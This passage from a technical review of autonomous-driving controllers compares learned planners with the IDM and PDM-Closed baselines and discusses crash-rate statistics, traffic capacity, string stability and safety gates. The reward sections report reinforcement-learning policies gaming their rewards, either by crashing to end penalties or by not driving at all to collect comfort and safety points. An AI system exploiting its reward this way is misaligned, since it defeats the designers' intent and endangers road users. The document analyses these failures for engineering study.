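| Plan-R1, after reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 87.7 | – |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | 97.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 98.1 |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan's score | 93.9 | 93.1 | 97.2 |

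All the learned planners in the table beat the plain IDM, but only the tuned version of CaRL beats PDM-Closed. Jaeger and colleagues call it the first purely learned planner to do so in both kinds of traffic. *CarPlanner* (2025), which also uses reinforcement learning, reports scores of 70.4 for the IDM and 90.1 for PDM-Closed on a second nuPlan test set. *MDG* (2025) presents a planner learned without reinforcement learning, which scored slightly below both PDM-Closed and CarPlanner.

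CaRL's winning version has a slightly worse collision score than PDM-Closed. It gains about four points on progress, which at a weight of 5/16 adds about 1.25 points to the total, while its extra collisions subtract about 0.9. In the total score, a planner can therefore offset one more collision per hundred drives by getting about three percentage points further along its routes. Tuned CaRL is above PDM-Closed if the floor is a nuPlan score, but it may not be if the floor is based on collisions.

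Tuning to one score can also worsen results in other simulators or on other measures. Jaeger and colleagues found that the tuned reward worked worse in CARLA, where the learner could earn points for comfort and safety by not driving at all, and they advise against using that reward in general. *When the Score Becomes the Target* reports that reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's score but also its peak jerk.

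In CARLA, the original CaRL reached a driving score of 64, compared with 73 for the rule-based planner PDM-Lite. The comparison is unfair because PDM-Lite receives information about upcoming hazards that no real sensor could supply. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

### Settings that decide the result

A single setting can determine whether the IDM is a strong or weak benchmark. When Dauner and colleagues lowered its maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its score with IDM traffic fell from 77 to 54. That left it 18 points behind the best learned planner of 2023, which it beats at the higher setting.

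A less obvious mismatch probably affected the results in *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022). Its learner observes the car ahead and the car behind, and its reward favours a headway of 1.26 seconds. In a test with a line of cars at 20 m/s, the learner's average headway was 1.18 seconds and the IDM's was 1.68, so the learner appeared to use the road much more efficiently.

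But an IDM car's headway is always longer than its T. With T = 1.26 s, s₀ = 2 m, a desired speed of 33.3 m/s and five-metre cars, the equilibrium gap at 20 m/s is 29.2 metres. Including the car's length, the headway is 1.71 seconds, close to the 1.68 in the test. The researchers therefore seem to have used the target headway as T. A headway of 1.26 seconds would require a T of about 0.84 seconds.

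The learner's smoother ride is harder to dismiss, but it depended on the target headway. Its average jerk in this test was 0.06 m/s³, a quarter of the IDM's. When the researchers reduced the target headway to 0.8 seconds, its jerk rose to 0.35, almost the same as the IDM's 0.37. The "human" drivers it outperformed were simulated IDM cars, so the title's "better-than-human" means better than the IDM with these settings.

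The fairest approach is to tune the IDM for the measure used in the comparison, about as carefully as the learner is tuned. A search over five settings takes little computing time compared with a billion training steps. Tuning the IDM to imitate a human driver, as in the Naples study, doesn't optimize that measure and can produce odd values. The Naples study found a desired speed of 33.7 m/s (over 120 km/h) on roads where the driver probably never had the chance to go that fast.

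### Traffic that follows the same formula

Many tests also use the IDM to drive the surrounding cars, which makes them predictable and unusually cooperative. Dauner and colleagues describe nuPlan's IDM cars as unrealistically passive because they never leave the centre of their lanes. Replayed cars, by contrast, seem aggressive because they do not react to the ego car.

The plain IDM scores 1.7 points higher in IDM traffic than in replayed traffic, while the Diffusion Planner, which learned from recordings, scores almost seven points lower. CaRL loses less than one point, but about half its training scenes had IDM traffic. Even a replay of the original human driver falls from 93.5 to 80.3, because it can't adapt to IDM cars that arrive at different times from the original traffic and runs into them.

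*nuPlan-R* (2025) tested this more directly by replacing the IDM cars with learned ones intended to behave more realistically. Rule-based planners and a hybrid planner based on PDM-Closed scored lower, while learned planners scored clearly higher. Part of the IDM's strength in the original benchmark therefore came from the traffic. But the new benchmark may favor learned planners if they and the simulated traffic learned the same behavior from similar recordings. Winning in both kinds of traffic is stronger evidence for a controller than winning in only one.

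Learned controllers can benefit from IDM traffic too, as the lane-changing student's higher crash rate among recorded cars suggests.

### How many drives a comparison needs

Crash rate is the most important measure, but it is also the hardest to compare because good controllers crash so rarely. After n drives without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. For 1,000 drives, this upper limit is about 0.3%.

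Comparing two controllers takes more drives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each controller needs about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

drives, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 drives per controller. Telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000.

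By this standard, many of the published differences are uncertain. In the Las Vegas test, the rates correspond to about 3 collisions for the learned planner with its filter, 9 without it and 15 for the IDM. If the controllers were equally safe, a split as uneven as 3 to 15 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the filtered planner was very probably safer than the IDM in that test. A split as uneven as 9 to 15 would occur about 30% of the time, so the data don't show that the unfiltered planner was safer than the IDM.

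On nuPlan with replayed traffic, the collision scores correspond to about 21 at-fault collisions for PDM-Closed and 31 for tuned CaRL. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The simulator also adds errors. Recorded human drives score 98.8 on collisions when the standard controller steers the car along the recorded path, and 99.8 when the simulator places the car exactly on it. That one-point error is larger than the difference between the two planners' collision scores.

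Testing both controllers in the same scenes can reduce the number of drives needed to compare them, because only scenes in which exactly one crashes count as evidence. Suppose the worse controller crashes in 2% of scenes and the better one crashes in half of those same scenes. Running both through about 800 shared scenes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 2,300 drives each if they were tested separately. If they crash in entirely different scenes, sharing scenes makes almost no difference to the number of drives needed. Others can make this comparison only if researchers publish the results for each scene.

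Even a perfect nuPlan result would be little evidence about rare crashes. The 1,118 scenes total less than five hours of driving, or about 140 kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. Completing them all without a collision would rule out only crash rates above one per 47 kilometres. Ruling out more than one crash per million kilometres takes three million kilometres without a crash. Testing on dangerous scenes reveals differences between controllers sooner, but the resulting crash rate no longer applies to ordinary driving.

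### A reference driver in regulation

Regulators use a comparable benchmark, although their reference driver is not the IDM. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which sets the minimum following distance mentioned earlier, an automated lane-keeping system should do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in critical situations. The guidance assumes this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If a car cuts in while travelling 30 km/h more slowly, and this driver takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, avoiding a collision requires a gap of about 16.5 metres. An IDM car that reacts at once and brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 4.3 metres. The regulatory driver is therefore easier to match in an emergency. But it is used to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, so any crash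 this driver would have avoided counts against the system, regardless of its average score.

### Is it a useful minimum?

The IDM is a convenient benchmark because it is readable, needs no training data and is easy to reproduce. Jaeger and colleagues list the same nuPlan scores for it as *MDG* does, and *When the Score Becomes the Target* reproduced PDM-Closed's scores to within 0.01 points. In 2023, comparisons with the IDM showed that elaborate learned planners drove worse than this simple formula.

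Beating the IDM, however, is weak evidence of safety. The plain IDM's collision score on nuPlan corresponds to at least 128 at-fault collisions in less than five hours, or about one every two minutes. A controller could halve that rate and still be far too dangerous. The IDM is also easy to beat on roads with obstacles it can't get around, as in the MetaDrive tests of PE-RLHF. PDM-Closed is a much stronger benchmark in city traffic, but like the IDM, it does not change lanes.

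The IDM is more useful for rejecting controllers than for approving them. A learned controller that can't beat a well-tuned IDM at following another car is not worth its extra complexity. If it does beat the IDM, its developers still need to show that it crashes no more often than the IDM does, in traffic that doesn't follow the IDM formula and over enough drives to detect a difference.

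## What the floor costs in speed, road capacity and comfort

A car that falls back on the IDM also adopts the IDM's gaps. In steady traffic this barely delays the passengers, because a car following at 1.5 seconds instead of 1.0 travels at the same speed and arrives half a second later. The longer gaps do leave room for fewer cars on the road. Passengers lose much time only when the IDM stays behind a slow car that the learned policy would have overtaken.

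### Cars per lane per hour

In steady traffic each car takes up its own length l plus the equilibrium gap s_e, so one lane carries

q = 3,600 · v / (s_e + l)

cars an hour. The figures below are for five-metre cars at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 33.3 m/s.

| IDM settings | Gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap 1.0 s, standstill gap 2 m | 23.6 | 2,520 |
| Time gap 1.5 s, standstill gap 2 m | 34.3 | 1,830 |
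| Time gap 1.5 s, standstill gap 10 m (as in PE-RLHF) | 42.9 | 1,500 |

The extra half second reduces the lane's capacity by 27%, and the extra eight metres of standstill gap reduce the remaining capacity by 18%. If only one car in ten has the ten-metre setting and the rest have the two-metre one, the lane carries about 1,790 cars, a loss of 2%. Even a large loss of capacity causes no delays when the road is half empty.

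For all three settings, the lane carries the most cars at close to 20 m/s. At 30 m/s the middle setting carries only 1,260 cars an hour, because the IDM's gap grows as a car nears its desired speed. Raising the desired speed to 40 m/s, with a separate limiter to enforce the speed limit, would raise this to about 1,750. The time gap would still be longer than the 1.5 seconds the designer asked for, so the extra gap is a by-product of the formula and not a safety choice.

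The worst-case braking rule needs less road than the IDM. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 6 m/s² for the ego car and 8 m/s² for the leader, and a two-metre margin, the smallest safe gap at 20 m/s is 20.3 metres. That allows 2,840 cars an hour, more than any of the three IDM settings. A delay of one second allows 2,040, still more than the IDM with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. Driving right at this limit would be uncomfortable, because cars would brake at every small slowdown ahead. But the comparison suggests that much of a cautious IDM's spacing is there for comfort, and that a designer could shorten it without losing the safety guarantee.

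### Safety rules on a simulated motorway

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, measured what safety rules cost a learned policy on a three-lane motorway in the SUMO simulator. Once a second, the policy chose to change lanes, hold its speed, or accelerate or brake at 1 or 2 m/s². Its desired speed was 21 m/s, and the surrounding cars were a mixture of faster and slower ones. Two rules could override its choice:

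- If the car is closing on its leader and the time gap is below 2(v − v_L)/d_max, where d_max is its hardest braking, it brakes at d_max until the speeds match.
- It may not change lanes if the gap to the new leader fails the same test, or if the car behind in the new lane is faster.

The team ran 100 one-minute drives for each entry in the table. "Imperfect" drivers drive with some randomness. SUMO's standard driver uses a different car-following formula from the IDM and can change lanes.

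| Slow cars' desired speed, other drivers | Learned policy without rules: speed (m/s) and collisions | With rules: speed (m/s) | SUMO's standard driver: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s, perfect | 20.71, 2% | 20.62 | 20.22 |
| 18 m/s, imperfect | 20.09, 3% | 20.08 | 19.57 |
| 16 m/s, perfect | 20.04, 2% | 19.87 | 18.41 |
| 16 m/s, imperfect | 19.87, 4% | 19.81 | 17.67 |

Neither the policy with rules nor SUMO's driver had any collisions. The rules reduced the learned policy's speed by at most 0.8%, and the policy kept 82% to 98% of its advantage over SUMO's driver. The difference of two to four collisions in any single row could be chance, but over all four rows there were 11 collisions without the rules and none with them. That would happen about once in 2,000 times if the rules had no effect.

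Makantasis and colleagues got a similar result when they made the task harder. The policy with rules averaged about 19.6 m/s with errors of up to 10% in the measured positions of other cars, and 19.5 m/s in simulated rain, with slower traffic and weaker brakes. It had no collisions in either test.

The losses were small partly because the rules are lenient. When the ego car and its leader travel at the same speed, the required time gap is zero, so the rules permit tailgating. The team assumed that cars on a motorway do not stop suddenly. Protection against emergency braking would require longer gaps, but the losses would still have been small here because the team trained and tested the policy in light traffic of 600 cars per lane per hour, or one car every 120 metres at 20 m/s.

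### Whether a braking wave grows

A floor can meet every safety requirement for one car and still make traffic worse by amplifying braking down a line of cars. If a leader slows briefly and each car behind brakes slightly more than the one in front of it, light braking at the front can cause a standstill dozens of cars back. The line is string stable if each car brakes slightly less than the one in front, so that the disturbance dies out.

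For small disturbances and cars that react without delay, a standard calculation shows when a line is stable. Let f_s be the change in a car's acceleration per metre of extra gap, f_v the change per metre per second of its own speed, and f_L the change per metre per second of the leader's speed. The line is string stable if

f_v² − f_L² ≥ 2f_s.

A car that reacts strongly to its gap tends to overshoot, which is why f_s counts against stability.

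With the IDM settings from the earlier worked case, the left side is 0.178 and the right side 0.152 at 20 m/s, so the line is stable. At 10 m/s the line is narrowly unstable, with 0.342 on the left and 0.349 on the right. Shortening the time gap to 1.0 seconds widens the shortfall, to 0.426 against 0.494. Lengthening the gap to 1.6 seconds would restore stability at 10 m/s but reduce road capacity. Keeping the 1.0-second gap and raising the maximum acceleration a from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s² would also restore stability without taking up more road, but cars would accelerate more sharply.

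Learned controllers can do better on both stability and spacing at once. Shi and colleagues' bilateral controller, which observes the cars ahead and behind, drove five of ten cars on a loop road.

| Controller | Average headway (s) | Average jerk (m/s³) | Average time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 2.67 | 0.23 | 23.2 |
| Bilateral formula, no learning | 2.18 | 0.34 | 29.0 |
| Learned, observing only the car ahead | 1.26 | 0.22 | 21.0 |
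| Learned, bilateral | 1.29 | 0.16 | 31.2 |

The difference in headway overstates the gain, because the team seems to have confused the target headway with the time gap when setting up the IDM. The differences in jerk and time to collision are more informative. The learned controller that observes only the car ahead was about as smooth as the IDM and had a slightly lower time to collision, so the bilateral controller's extra observation probably accounts for much of its improvement. The bilateral controller also beat the IDM on string stability when the team made a lead car's speed oscillate.

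Other groups train controllers directly for stability. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the learned controller drives the third car in a line and earns reward for damping the oscillations that reach it. The simulated car's mass, engine response and tyre grip vary, since a controller that damps oscillations in a light car may respond too slowly in a heavy one.

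### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues ran the largest road test of a learned controller for this purpose. They put it on 100 Nissan Rogues near Nashville in the morning rush hour, with a human driver in each car (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, 2024).

The learned policy chose the speed setting of the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control and one of its three gap settings, about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Software kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The factory system operated the accelerator and brake to follow the car ahead, so it served as the baseline in place of the IDM.

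An earlier version, which controlled acceleration directly, had different safeguards in simulation:

- A failsafe braked at 3 m/s² when time to collision fell below six seconds. It calculated this as if the ego car were 13% plus 1 m/s faster than it really was, so it also reacted to tailgating at a matched speed. At 30 m/s it required a gap of 30 metres.
- A gap-closing rule accelerated the car when the gap exceeded both 120 metres and six seconds.

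The failsafe helped training but could not have been the only protection on the road. A car braking at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 150 metres to stop, while a leader braking at 8 m/s² from the same speed stops in 56 metres.

Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4% of cars used the deployed controller and compared it with simulated traffic in which every car followed the IDM. The figures below are for one of the two systems they tested for recommending speeds to the cars.

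| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Cars through per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17.5% | +1.7% | −2.1% |
| Free flow | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |

The savings come from longer gaps. If a leader slows from 20 to 10 m/s for five seconds, a car with 50 metres of extra gap can hold its speed, and nobody behind it has to brake. With one such car in 25, the extra gap averages only two metres per car. A minimum gap therefore does not restrict this controller, which saves by staying well above it. Simulated IDM cars, by contrast, mostly drove at about the failsafe's minimum gap.

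The same caution can slow driving too much in the wrong conditions. The deployed controller combined two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. When the low-speed network was used alone in free-flowing traffic, it cut fuel use by 25% but also cut average speed by 27.5%. Switching networks at 60 mph removed this slowdown.

The IDM in these simulations also left the learned controller more to improve than an IDM tuned for stability would have. Jang and colleagues deliberately chose string-unstable settings to imitate human drivers: a time gap of 1.24 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². By the condition above, a line of cars with these settings is unstable at speeds below about 20 m/s. At 10 m/s, a wave with a period of 40 seconds grows by about 1% per car and doubles over some 70 cars.

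On the road, the team could not know how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, so they used 276 roadside cameras to compare cars at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled car, and cars there used less fuel. In slower traffic, a measure of the combined spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 within 300 metres and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

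These results are consistent with the simulations but do not establish the size of the saving, because cars close behind a controlled car drove more slowly on average. The study measured fuel use per unit of time, which tends to fall with speed even if fuel use per mile does not. The team calls its findings preliminary.

Smoothing traffic does not require a learned controller, either. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same week of tests, a single car with a hand-written controller, driving in one of four lanes, reduced the oscillations around it. In the stop-and-go simulation, the best hand-written candidate cut fuel use by 15%, close to the deployed controller's 17.5%.

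### Reward weights

The early reward functions for the Interstate 24 controller show how the weights determine the kind of caution a controller learns. The first version penalized only the car's own fuel use and hard acceleration. In simulation, cars either crashed, which ended the penalties, or opened huge gaps. A second version added a penalty for triggering the safeguards, but the crashes continued and most of the controllers increased fuel use. The third also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind and looked further ahead. It stopped the crashes and raised fuel economy by 20%, but the car stayed at the largest gap the rules allowed. Adding a small penalty on the gap produced reasonable spacing and a fuel economy gain of 23%.

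Some reward functions predictably lead a policy to crash to escape a penalty. If each step of waiting incurs a penalty p, the discounted total for waiting indefinitely is p/(1 − γ), or 100p when γ is 0.99. A collision that ends the drive gives a higher return unless its penalty is larger than that total. In the motorway study, driving at 16 m/s instead of 21 reduced the reward by 12.5 points a second, or about 650 discounted points over a one-minute drive, while the fixed penalty for a collision was 20. Another penalty term rose steeply at very short distances, so the total penalty for a crash was more than 20, but the reward weights may partly explain why the policy needed rules to stop it crashing.

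Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, address the problem by penalizing risk before a collision happens. Their reward scales every term to the same range, then gives the most weight to progress and risk, less to lane position and speed, and the least to comfort. The risk term depends on the distances that worst-case braking would require. Waiting too long ends the drive without a penalty, so the car gains nothing by crashing into an obstacle that blocks its way.

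At junctions without traffic lights, this reward cut collision rates by 21% on average compared with earlier rewards, and the cars also got further along their routes. Better weights can improve both safety and progress when the old ones were poor, but they do not create a safety floor, since about four-fifths of the collisions remained.

### Limits on risk

A designer can also set a limit on risk and let the training find the weight. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, train a policy to maximize its return J_R while keeping its expected total cost J_C, which counts collisions and risky manoeuvres, below a limit η. The training solves

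max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ(J_C − η).

The multiplier λ sets how heavily risk counts against the policy. It rises while the policy exceeds the risk limit and falls while the policy is within it.

The limit, η, ranges from 0 to 0.1 and depends on the user's risk preference and the traffic. It is small for a cautious user in heavy traffic and large for a bold user in light traffic. For example, a risk preference of 45% in fairly light traffic gives an η of 0.0595. The system also simulates each chosen action a few steps ahead and replaces it if it would lead to a collision.

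| Controller, densest traffic | Success | Collision rate | Average cost | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no limit or action check | 94.5% | 0.010 | 0.44 | 11.59 |
| Learned, with limit only | 97.2% | 0.003 | 0.23 | 12.08 |
| Full method | 99.0% | 0.003 | 0.02 | 11.87 |
| Planner without learning | 98.5% | 0.012 | – | 10.44 |

The full method took about 0.3 seconds longer per merge than the unrestricted learner in the densest traffic, and half that in lighter traffic. Its average cost was far lower, but the results don't prove that it reduces collisions. Over 1,200 test drives at three traffic densities, the rates correspond to about five collisions with the full method and nine with the unrestricted learner. The comparison with the planner is more conclusive, because the planner had about 20 collisions, four times as many as the full method, though it merged more than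 a second faster.

Users who accept more risk may gain nothing from it in this task. When Li and colleagues varied the limit from 0.001 to 0.1, the cost changed a great deal but the reward hardly changed, and both were best at 0.01. A limit of 0.1 therefore added risk without improving the drive, and the smallest limit mainly slowed training. Before offering users a choice of limits, a designer should check that the extra risk saves them time.

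### A cautious baseline or a strict gate

A controller with a gate can lose performance because its baseline is cautious or because its gate rarely opens. Suppose a car takes up L_l metres of road under the learned policy and L_b under the baseline, and the gate is open for a share p of the time. The average car then takes up

L_l + (1 − p)(L_b − L_l)

metres. The extra road is a product of the two kinds of caution, so it is small if either of them is small. The table assumes that the learned policy drives like an IDM with a 1.0-second time gap, and that cars have time to settle at their new gaps after each switch.

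| Share of time the gate is open | Cars per hour, baseline with 2 m standstill gap | Cars per hour, baseline with 10 m standstill gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,520 | 2,520 |
| 90% | 2,430 | 2,360 |
| 50% | 2,120 | 1,880 |
| 10% | 1,880 | 1,570 |
| 0% | 1,830 | 1,500 |

Even the very cautious baseline reduces road capacity by only 6% if the gate is open 90% of the time. If the gate is open just 10% of the time, the learned policy is barely worth using, and retuning the baseline would raise capacity by about 310 cars an hour without requiring more trust in the network.

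A strict test reduces performance most when the learned policy gains a little at every step, and less when most of its advantage comes from a few clear cases, as in the left-turn experiment.

The manoeuvres the baseline can perform matter as much as the following gap it keeps. If it never overtakes, as IDM-MOBIL never did in the PE-RLHF tests, the ego car stays behind a slow car each time the gate closes there. Driving ten kilometres at 16 m/s instead of 21 m/s takes two and a half minutes longer, and a shorter time gap would not recover any of that time.

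A floor can also prevent the behaviour that produces a controller's gain. If every car kept the bilateral controller's headway of 1.29 seconds, the road would carry about 2,800 cars an hour. A minimum time gap of 1.5 seconds would raise the headway to at least 1.75 seconds at 20 m/s and cut the flow to at most about 2,060 cars an hour. The same minimum would barely affect a wave-smoothing controller, which works by keeping longer gaps.

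The traffic gains that a safety floor might reduce can be large. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022) typically improved traffic by 15 to 60% over simulated human driving in six road systems, and they name a reliable safety fallback as a condition for using such controllers on real roads. To measure how much of a gain the fallback removes, a team can test the baseline, the learned policy and the combination of the two on the same drives. If the learned policy drives better than the baseline, the difference between them is the most that the floor can remove, and the result for the combination shows how much of it the gate does remove.
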